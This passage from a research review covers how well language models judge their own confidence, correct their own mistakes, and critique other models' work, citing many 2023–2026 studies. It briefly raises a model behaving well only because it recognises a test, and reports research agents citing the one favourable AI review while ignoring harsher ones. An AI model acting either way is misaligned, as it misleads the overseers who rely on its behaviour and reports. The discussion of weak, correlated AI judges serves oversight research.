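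The gain in discrimination carried over to three other sets of factual questions, where the 3B model's d′ rose from 0.19–0.34 to 0.60–1.17. It carried over less well to school science questions that require reasoning, where d′ rose from 0.25 to 0.39. The right level of confidence did not always carry over. On NQ Open, one of the factual sets, the rate at which the 3B model's "yes" or "no" matched its results fell from 82.8% before training to 62.4% afterwards. The model became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but it said "yes" too often on questions harder than those it had trained on. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2022.

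To test whether the model was only reacting to familiar topics, Park and colleagues first taught the 1.5B model half of a set of facts about fictional events. ESMA training on ordinary trivia then raised its d′ on the fictional questions from 0.20 to 0.65. This is good evidence that the skill extends to new information, but it does not entirely rule out familiarity. The model learned the facts by practising on the same questions it was later tested on, so recognising those questions might have been enough to produce the gain.

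Park and colleagues also compared ESMA with methods with different aims. A method designed for calibration cut the 1.5B model's calibration error from 80.4 points to 7.8 but raised its AUROC only from 0.67 to 0.70. R-Tuning, which teaches a model to refuse questions beyond its knowledge, did very well on its own measure, but accuracy dropped from 43.0% to 21.2% and d′ fell below zero.

These training experiments all used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the size of the gains may not apply to a flagship model. Errors of association would be a harder test for any of the methods, because a reward can teach a model to lower its confidence only if its wrong answers differ detectably from its right ones. Cheang and colleagues found little such difference for mistakes like the one about Obama's birthplace.

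## Can models find and correct their own mistakes?

Training can make a model less confident in its wrong answers, but lower confidence doesn't correct them. To correct its own mistake, a model has to notice that something is wrong, locate the error and repair it. Suppose it calculates the cost of five boxes at £16 each plus £4 for delivery, writes 5 × 16 = 96 and gives a total of £100. It might notice that £100 seems too much for five boxes, locate the error in the multiplication, and repair it by changing 96 to 80 and the total to £84.

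Any of these steps can fail. The model may flag the total as possibly wrong but attribute the error to the delivery charge, or find the faulty multiplication and replace 96 with 90. It can also skip the first two steps and redo the whole calculation, which may give the right total without identifying the mistake. That is enough for a customer who only wants the price, but an engineer fixing a program needs to know which line is wrong.

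Most of the research concerns intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises an answer using only its own assessment of that answer. The model gets no external feedback, which is information from outside the model about whether the answer is correct, such as a test result.

### When does a second look raise accuracy?

A model that revises all its answers will fix some wrong ones and spoil some right ones. Let a be its initial accuracy, f the share of wrong answers it fixes and b the share of right answers it spoils. Its accuracy after revision is:

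$$a' = a + (1-a)f - ab$$

If a model answers a fraction a of questions correctly, then fixes a fraction f of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction b of its right ones, its accuracy rises only if (1 − a)f is greater than ab. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 questions right, fixes 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. It gains 6 answers and loses 8, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, even though it is three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Careless revision is riskier for more accurate models, because f has to be more than four times b at 80% accuracy and more than 19 times b at 95%.

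Further rounds don't solve the problem. If f and b stay the same, accuracy moves towards f/(f + b), which is 75% in this example. A model that starts at 80% falls to 78% and then 76.8%, while one that starts at 50% rises to 60% and then 66%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives this limit for repeated attempts at a single question. Across many questions, f will probably fall from round to round, because the remaining mistakes are harder to fix.

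### From the 2023 result to newer models

The best-known negative result comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which found that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without external feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) attributed this failure to models being unable to find logical mistakes, which they could repair once shown the location. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no earlier work in which prompted LLMs had successfully corrected themselves using their own feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to it.

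*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured the steps of self-correction separately in older models, including GPT-3.5. A Claude model detected only 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1%, probably because it could solve a problem again without first noticing what was wrong. When it was given its own guess about where the error was, it corrected only 12.8%, so a wrong location can evidently be worse than no location.

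*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, September 2026) reports f and b for newer models. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), school mathematics (GSM8K) and questions about cause and effect (Corr2Cause). Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test. The table gives percentages for six of these combinations, with changes in percentage points.

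| Model | Test | Accuracy before | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 17.4 | 35.0 | 19.1 | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BoolQ | 89.3 | 35.0 | 5.4 | −1.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | BoolQ | 85.8 | 20.7 | 1.4 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 79.5 | 48.1 | 4.2 | +6.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Corr2Cause | 64.2 | 26.5 | 3.4 | +7.3 |
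| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | GSM8K | 92.5 | 27.3 | 2.5 | −0.3 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, but the smaller one changed a far larger share of its right answers to wrong ones. It still gained 25.5 points because it had so few right answers to begin with. Phi-4-reasoning-plus revised its answers about equally well on both tests, but improved its score only on the one where it had made many mistakes at first.

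Some of these gains may come from poor first attempts. A score of 17.4% is very low for Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, and Zhang shows that token limits and the way a program extracts the answer can change the results. On GSM8K, Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached its limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens on about half its first attempts, so it was often revising an answer it had not finished working out.

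The wording of the request also matters. Zhang tried five revision prompts with 11 models on BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral prompt lowered it the least. Prompts that pushed harder for a change changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right.

If a model knew which of its answers were doubtful, it could revise only those. Zhang tested this idea with a program that used signals from the first answer, including the model's confidence, to decide whether to ask for a revision. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% with the program. But on Corr2Cause, the program blocked all of the 28-point gain that Qwen3-Coder-30B would have made through revision. Zhang calls these results exploratory because he can't establish from his records that the test questions were fully separate from the data used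 to build the program.

### Does revision work better when answers are easy to check?

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in June on tasks that differ in how easily a model can check its answer. The easiest to check is SAT, where the model has to set each variable in a long logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Finding the right settings can take a long search, but checking them takes only one pass through the formula.

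The table compares SAT with the multiple-choice parts of two tests whose answers are harder to check, BBEH (a set of difficult reasoning problems) and Humanity's Last Exam. All figures are percentages, and the shares of answers fixed and spoiled come from the published counts.

| Model | Test | Before | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAT | 75.6 | 74 | 0 | 93.6 |
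| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH | 35.0 | 20 | 38 | 34.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0 | 12 | 77 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | SAT | 97.0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | BBEH | 84.0 | 25 | 3 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2 | 16 | 27 | 35.4 |

On SAT, Haiku fixed most of its mistakes and didn't make any correct answers wrong. Stav and colleagues also had two LLMs rate how easy each BBEH task was to check, and revision tended to help more on the tasks rated easier to check.

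The small gains on Humanity's Last Exam are not good evidence that the models could find their mistakes. Haiku changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and still improved, because only 11% of its answers were right at first. If it had guessed at random among five options on every question, it would have scored about 20%.

Having a model review its answer also uses more computing power than having it answer once. A fair comparison would give the model the same number of extra attempts without any self-critique and take its most common answer. Stav and colleagues left this comparison for later work, so some of the gains may come from the extra attempt rather than from checking.

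Models can turn right answers into wrong ones when they revise their work, even if the answers are easy to check. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, and one line of arithmetic is enough to check a solution. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-R1 to criticise and rewrite its solutions using a standard method called Self-Refine. Its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 52.0% because it replaced about 45% of its right answers with wrong ones.

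Wan and colleagues obtained better results by having the model describe the type of problem, its variables and its constraints, and then use this description to solve the problem again. GPT-4o-mini's score on the Game of 24 rose from 38.8% to 87.8% this way. The method doesn't involve looking for errors, so the improvement is weak evidence that the model can locate its mistakes.

### Does it matter whose mistake it is?

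A model may be able to recognise an error and still ignore it in its own work. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by planting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. The errors ranged from simple slips, such as a claim that 1 + 1 is 3, to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions.

Tsui uses the term "self-correction blind spot" for how much less often a model recovers from errors in its own reply than from the same errors in the user's message. If a model recovers from 60 of 100 errors in the user's message but only 21 of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 21/60, or 65%. The average for 14 open-weight models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

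Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table shows the percentage of cases in which models reached the right answer after an error in their own reply.

| Model | No addition | With "Wait" | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| Phi-4 | 32.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8 | 85.6 | 87.6 |

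Qwen3-32B clearly had the knowledge to correct most of these errors, since the word "Wait" was enough to make it do so. But every reply in this test contained an error, so the test measures f but not b, which is how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

Planted errors are also easier to catch than a model's own. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made naturally and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Models therefore leave at least some mistakes uncorrected because they ignore errors in their own replies, but the other 90% or so may have a different cause, such as missing knowledge. A model that has wrongly learned that Obama was born in Chicago will probably accept the claim from anyone. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* that self-critique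 cannot supply knowledge the model lacks.

In June 2026, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, extended Tsui's comparison to more sources. Their experiment worked as follows:

1. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning.
2. They kept only the problems on which the model failed to point out the error unprompted.
3. They asked the model to check its reasoning. In some conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a message from the user, the output of a calculator or an entry in the system's memory.
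4. An LLM judge decided whether the model had explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

The table shows how often it did, in per cent, with 30 problems in each row.

| Model and task | Own reasoning | User | Calculator | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0 | 60.0 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0 | 93.3 | 26.7 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 70.0 |
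| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning), arithmetic | 76.7 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 93.3 |

At least one of the new labels led to significantly more flagging in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Repetition alone doesn't explain the increase, because repeating the claim inside Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning raised the model's flagging rate by only 6.7 points. Chen and colleagues also gave the same model a general warning that its earlier thoughts might contain errors, but it flagged the claim in only 3.3% of cases.

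The new labels did not significantly change the final answers, because the models often recalculated correctly without mentioning the mistake. But with only 30 problems per combination, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In a separate test, the source of a planted claim had a large effect on the answer. On problems it had already solved, Qwen2.5-72B gave the planted claim as its answer 83% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from elsewhere.

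The model's scepticism towards outside claims is easily weakened. Adding one sentence that told it to treat its memory as true raised the rate from 3.3% to 70%. Relabelling is also an incomplete method of correction because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, it does not locate errors, so someone must already know which claim to relabel.

### Can a model make the repair once it knows what is wrong?

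In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models to see whether repair is as easy as Tyen and colleagues' result might suggest. Each model wrote a short text that had to meet exact requirements, and a program then listed everything still wrong with it. For example, the program might report that a draft had 112 words instead of 100. The model could revise the text up to eight times. The table shows the percentage of texts that met every requirement within that limit, for seven of the models.

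| Model | Exact length | Required words and positions | Sentence rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 |

Models can therefore fail to fix a draft even when the feedback is complete and correct, though the two strongest models almost never did. Size doesn't explain the differences among the others. When Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Qwen3 14B revised the same drafts, which Qwen had written, Llama succeeded on 84.6% of the exact-length tasks and Qwen on 15.8%.

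In 79–90% of failed runs, depending on the type of task, the model repeated a complete draft it had already tried. Jiang and colleagues deleted the earlier drafts and feedback from the conversation to test whether these were keeping the model stuck. For two models on the exact-length task, this raised the chance of a new draft by 42 and 49 points, but raised final success by only 11 and 5 points.

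These tasks involve counting and arranging words. They show that a model can fail to correct a mistake even when the mistake has been identified, but not how well GPT-5.6 Sol would repair a mathematical proof.

Small models were poor at writing hints to correct their own mistakes, even when they were shown the right answer. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, gave models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own wrong reasoning and the correct answer. Each model wrote a hint that did not reveal the answer, then tried the question again with only that hint. Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points on average, and models with built-in reasoning gained no more than the others.

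That gain is very small given that the models retried only the questions they had got wrong, so they could not change any right answers to wrong ones. Some of it may come from having a second try. Longer hints tended to go with smaller gains, and many were repetitive or irrelevant.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that fails with the answer in view would also fail without it. This doesn't quite follow, because writing a useful hint is a separate skill from finding a mistake. A model might identify exactly where it went wrong and still be unable to explain the error without giving away the answer.

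### How far do reasoning models overturn the 2023 conclusion?

The strongest evidence against the 2023 conclusion comes from models that correct themselves before they answer. Reinforcement learning can encourage this directly, because a chain of thought that goes wrong, recovers and reaches the right answer gets the same reward as one that was right throughout. Training therefore strengthens the recovery too. Some methods, such as SCoRe, which Jiang and colleagues cite, specifically train a model to improve its answer over several turns.

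Tsui found that reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and traced the difference to their training texts. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However". The typical example contained none in five ordinary collections of example replies, but 30 in one large collection of reasoning models' output and 170 in another. Training Llama-3.1-8B further on only 5,306 examples of reasoning models' output cut its blind spot by 76%. The blind spot shrank on mathematics even though over 98% of the examples came from other subjects, which suggests that the model learned a general habit of correcting itself.

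In a small check by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 pointed out the planted error every time, even when it was in the model's own reasoning. Qwen3-30B, also a reasoning model, flagged the error in its own reasoning in only 53.3% of cases, no more often than Claude Sonnet 4. Visible corrections also don't guarantee a right answer, since backtracking was more common in the wrong chains of thought in AbductionBench.

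Asking a reasoning model to revise after it has answered is less promising. Wan and colleagues tried four standard revision methods on five sets of puzzles and mathematics problems. All four lowered average accuracy for DeepSeek-R1, from 69% to between 45% and 63%, and for o3-mini, from 73% to between 49% and 72%. The lowest o3-mini figure includes a drop from 86.7% to zero on the Game of 24, which looks more like a formatting failure than the result of the model revising its answers.

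The accuracy condition helps to explain why. A model that checks its steps as it goes will already have corrected many of the mistakes it can recognise. It therefore starts a separate revision with a higher a and fewer mistakes to correct, and those that remain are harder to find, which lowers f.

The claim that LLMs cannot correct their own reasoning is too strong for current systems. Reasoning models correct mistakes within a chain of thought, and several ordinary models can do so after answering when the answer is easy to check. But asking a model to reconsider without giving it new information can still lower its accuracy. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) recommends measuring both the wrong answers that self-revision corrects and the right answers it corrupts, and applies the same approach to other steps in LLM systems.

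These studies tested few of the strongest models. The most capable model Stav and colleagues tested was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which gained only one to three points on SAT and BBEH. Zhang tested only open-weight models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 took part only in the experiment with exact feedback, so they did not have to find their own errors. None of these studies measured how often GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 corrects its wrong answers, or changes right answers to wrong ones, without outside help.

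## When can a model's critique be relied on?

If a model overlooks its own mistakes, another model may catch them. LLMs already grade answers, supply the rewards used to train other models, and review drafts of research papers. Anyone who relies on these critiques needs to know how many faults they miss and whether a second critic would miss the same ones.

### How can each weakness spoil a critique?

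A critic has to think of a fault before it can report it. GPT-5.4 found the right diagnosis much less often without a list of candidates, and the models tested in HypoSpace kept proposing the same few explanations. A critic with the same weakness would miss faults it would recognise if they were suggested, and asking it for ten more criticisms might mostly produce repeats of the first few. This is an inference, because those experiments used diseases and puzzles, not reviews of finished work. A direct test would be to plant a fault in a piece of work and compare how often critics find it with and without a list of possible faults.

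A critic may also judge unfamiliar work by familiar patterns, as GPT-5.5 did when it treated a new game as Breakout. It could then reject a sound argument that looks odd or accept a faulty one that looks normal. The evidence that this happens in critiques is mostly indirect. In one case, Melissa Lee, a professor at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check a prominent mathematical result from another OpenAI model. GPT-5.6 Sol replied that the result was a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. Without that audit, Lee could not tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol had recognised a bad proof or failed to follow a good one.

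More direct evidence suggests that a critic's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a 2025 study that found LLM judges poorly calibrated on questions where people disagree. A critic's confidence also cannot reflect a fault it has not considered. Suppose 30 of 100 programs have a fault, and a critic misses 20% of the faults and wrongly flags 10% of the sound programs. It passes 6 faulty programs and 63 sound ones, so about 9% of those it passes are faulty. If it reports 99% confidence in each pass, it is wrong about nine times as often as that confidence implies.

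### What is a second critic worth?

Suppose two critics each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they always fail together, both miss 20%, and the second critic adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share depends on the correlation ρ between their misses:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

Here m is the share of faults that each critic misses. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured such correlations by having LLM judges pick the better of two responses from RewardBench, a test with an answer key. The table applies their figures to the example.

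| Pair of critics | Correlation | Faults both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 4% |
| A frontier model and a small open-weight model | 0.07 | 5.1% |
| Frontier models from different companies | 0.42 | 10.7% |
| Two of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 13.0% |
| Always fail together | 1 | 20% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, since three accurate judges would all appear wrong on a mislabelled pair. Hossain and colleagues also found that frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did.

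Pairing a frontier model with a small one gives more independence, but the small models were right only 66% of the time. Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models roughly doubled the independent evidence. The larger panel's majority vote was still right less often (91.5%) than a majority vote of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (93.3%).

Earlier studies had pointed to shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a stronger effect: models that erred chose the same wrong option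 87% of the time. At least one of its 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

A standard formula converts the average correlation among n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Kohli asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, a thousand judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

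The answer key in Kohli's experiment was the majority view of 100 people, who disagreed on many of the items. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable minority readings. But the pattern also appeared on α-NLI, where the judge chooses the better of two explanations. The panel scored 88.7% and the best single judge 91.2%. This is direct evidence that critics can share errors when choosing between explanations, but it does not test whether they overlook the same explanations when they have to come up with their own.

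### Do judges favour similar models?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine LLM judges mark answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. They measured the similarity between a judge and a model by how often the two gave the same answers beyond what their accuracy would explain. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this arose because the more similar models were also more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35–0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

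Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% against the small Qwen model's 41%.

Shared mistakes can produce this bias even if the judge has no preference for its own family. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks another model's answer right whenever it matches the judge's. The table shows how the judge would mark a weaker and a stronger model if two models that both get a question wrong give the same answer 60% of the time.

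| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 60 | 95 |
| Correct answers that match the judge's | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong answers that match the judge's | 12 | 3 |
| Score from the judge | 72 | 83 |

The judge overrates the weaker model by 12 points because it accepts the mistakes they share. It underrates the stronger model by 12 points because it rejects all 15 of that model's correct answers to questions the judge gets wrong, and accepts only three of that model's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real judges. The pattern is a particular problem when a judge supervises a more capable model.

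The evidence for direct self-preference is less consistent. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that all the multimodal models it tested, which process images as well as text, favoured their own outputs to some degree. *CAREBench* (2026), which used frontier models to judge responses about child safety, found no strong pattern of self-preference. Choosing a judge from another company may therefore avoid some favouritism, but it will not remove mistakes that both companies' models make.

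### Which checkers are most independent?

The table lists possible checkers roughly from least to most independent of the model that did the work. The order can change in some cases. For example, a verifier trained from the same base model as the model it checks may be less independent than an ordinary model from another company.

| Checker | What it shares with the author | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
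| The same model, in the same conversation | Its training and its earlier reasoning | Errors it has already committed to |
| A fresh copy | Its training | Faults that require knowledge the model lacks |
| A different model | Probably much of the same training text | Common misconceptions |
| A trained verifier | Depends on the model and data behind it | Faults unlike those in its training |
| A program test | Little, if someone else wrote the test | Cases the test does not cover |
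| A proof checker | None of the model's judgement | A formal statement that differs from the intended claim |
| A human expert | Least, though experts also learn from the same literature | Faults that take too long to find |

A fresh copy of the model should help when the original ignores an error only because the error is in its own reasoning. In further tests on Qwen2.5-72B, Chen and colleagues found that part of the increase in flagging came from marking off the false claim with a plain boundary, such as brackets, and the rest came from labelling it as an entry in the system's memory.

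According to Tayal and colleagues, having several models debate the work helps only when the models really differ, and current debate methods do not consistently beat simpler single-model methods.

Testing a program provides new information, which is why access to an interpreter could help so much in the esoteric-language tasks. But the model can still attribute a failed test to the wrong line of code. The test is also much less independent if the same model wrote it, because the model may have left out the case its program cannot handle.

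### Is checking easier than producing?

The best argument for relying on critique is that a solution can be much easier to check than to find. OpenAI reported that a model took about 88 hours to develop a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

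A specific criticism is often easy to check. If a critic claims that line 12 of a program divides by zero, a programmer can look at line 12. A verdict of "no fault found" gives the programmer no such place to look. A critic that misses many faults can therefore still help to find some, as long as it does not raise too many false alarms. But its failure to find a fault is a poor reason to approve the work.

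Training can make a model a better critic. DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, has a verifier that looks for problems in a written proof and scores it. A verifier rewarded only for accurate scores could give a bad proof the right low score while inventing the fault. DeepSeek therefore added a second check on whether the reported faults were real, and then used the verifier's scores to train a model to write proofs. The system reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That result also depended on a lot of computing power at test time, so it does not show how much the verifier contributed.

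Even in mathematics, checking ordinary written proofs can be hard. In February 2026, OpenAI tried the ten research problems of First Proof, a challenge set by expert mathematicians, and used ChatGPT to help verify its attempts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness in such problems is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI thought at least five attempts were probably right, but that one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

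Mohammed Abouzaid, a mathematician on the First Proof team, said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models made mistakes no human who knew the terms would make. Experience with human errors may therefore be less useful for finding a model's errors.

Explanations are also harder to check because a critic has to think of good rival explanations, which is part of the work of producing one. Someone who suspects that rain made the lawn wet, for example, has to consider whether a sprinkler would explain it better. Training a verifier for explanations requires many reliable verdicts, which are much easier to get for proofs than for claims about why something happened.

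Judging research also involves questions on which experts often disagree, such as whether the problem matters and whether the evidence is sufficient. In experiments in 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A verifier trained on such decisions would learn partly from noise.

### What happened when AI reviewed AI research?

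Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. They could get reviews from another agent that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

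The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults. One original author complained that the personality traits in the first paper looked hand-picked, and the agent had said the same in its final review. For the second paper, both the human and the AI reviewer objected that a few failed methods could not show that no method would work.

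The AI reviewers had therefore thought of these faults, which is direct evidence that critics don't always fail at that step. The problem was that the reviews listed serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them as similarly important. The agents mainly added caveats and narrowed their claims, and kept their basic approach.

The criticism did help one agent remove a false claim. After a reviewer demanded stronger experiments, the agent compared its method with a rival method and found that its main claim was wrong. But neither agent used the criticism to develop a better answer to the research question.

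The reviewing agent never accepted a draft, which agrees with the experts' verdicts on the two final papers. But a reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish its accuracy. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports, although the other reviews were much less favourable.

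The sample was very small, and the human graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, and saw nearly all the same failures.

### What did proof checking add to OpenAI's mathematics?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

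The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on whether outside experts or OpenAI's own audit found the problem.

Three withdrawals in a day do not give an error rate, because mathematicians had not had time to examine most of the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of them to be right or fixable but some to have serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He is mainly concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

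A proof that passes Lean's check is very strong evidence for the formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement matches the manuscript's claim, and Lean does not test whether the result is new or important. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant, with just one formally verified.

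OpenAI had been more cautious with a smaller release in August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company helped to formalise those proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. With the October release, it left much more of the checking to readers.

### What does this imply for training and safety research?

When an LLM judge supplies the rewards in training, it can reinforce mistakes that it shares with the model being trained. Suppose the model attempts a question eight times. Three attempts are right, three contain an error that the judge also makes, and two contain errors that it catches. The judge gives the first six a reward of 1. Under the reinforcement learning method described at the start, each of those six gets a weight of about +0.58, so training reinforces the shared error as strongly as the right answer.

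Developers sometimes keep only training examples on which several judges agree, but this does not remove errors the judges share. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted labels to measure the judges' accuracy and find their shared errors. Differences between models can also be useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on data labelled by weaker ones. Across 12 pairs, the stronger model gained more on tasks where the two models differed more.

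A model that is accurate on one kind of judgement may be less accurate on another. GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% on RewardBench but only 71% on PKU-SafeRLHF, which uses paired responses to test judgements about safety. Their majority vote on PKU-SafeRLHF was right 68% of the time. People may also disagree about some of those pairs, but the result is still a reason to test a model on the kind of decision it will make.

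Reviewing safety research is usually more like reviewing the NeurIPS papers than checking a Lean proof. If researchers claim that a model behaves well because it has learned to be honest, a reviewer has to consider other explanations, such as the model recognising that it is being tested. A critic similar to the author may miss the same explanations the author missed. This is an inference from separate findings, although one paper in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues came from the UK AI Security Institute and concerned control of LLM personas.

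A laboratory could reduce the risk by using programs to rerun the code and statistics, and models from several developers to point out possible faults. Human experts would then decide which faults matter and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The laboratory could also plant faults to measure how many the models miss. This would give a miss rate only for the kinds of fault it planted, and the rate for unexpected kinds could be much higher.
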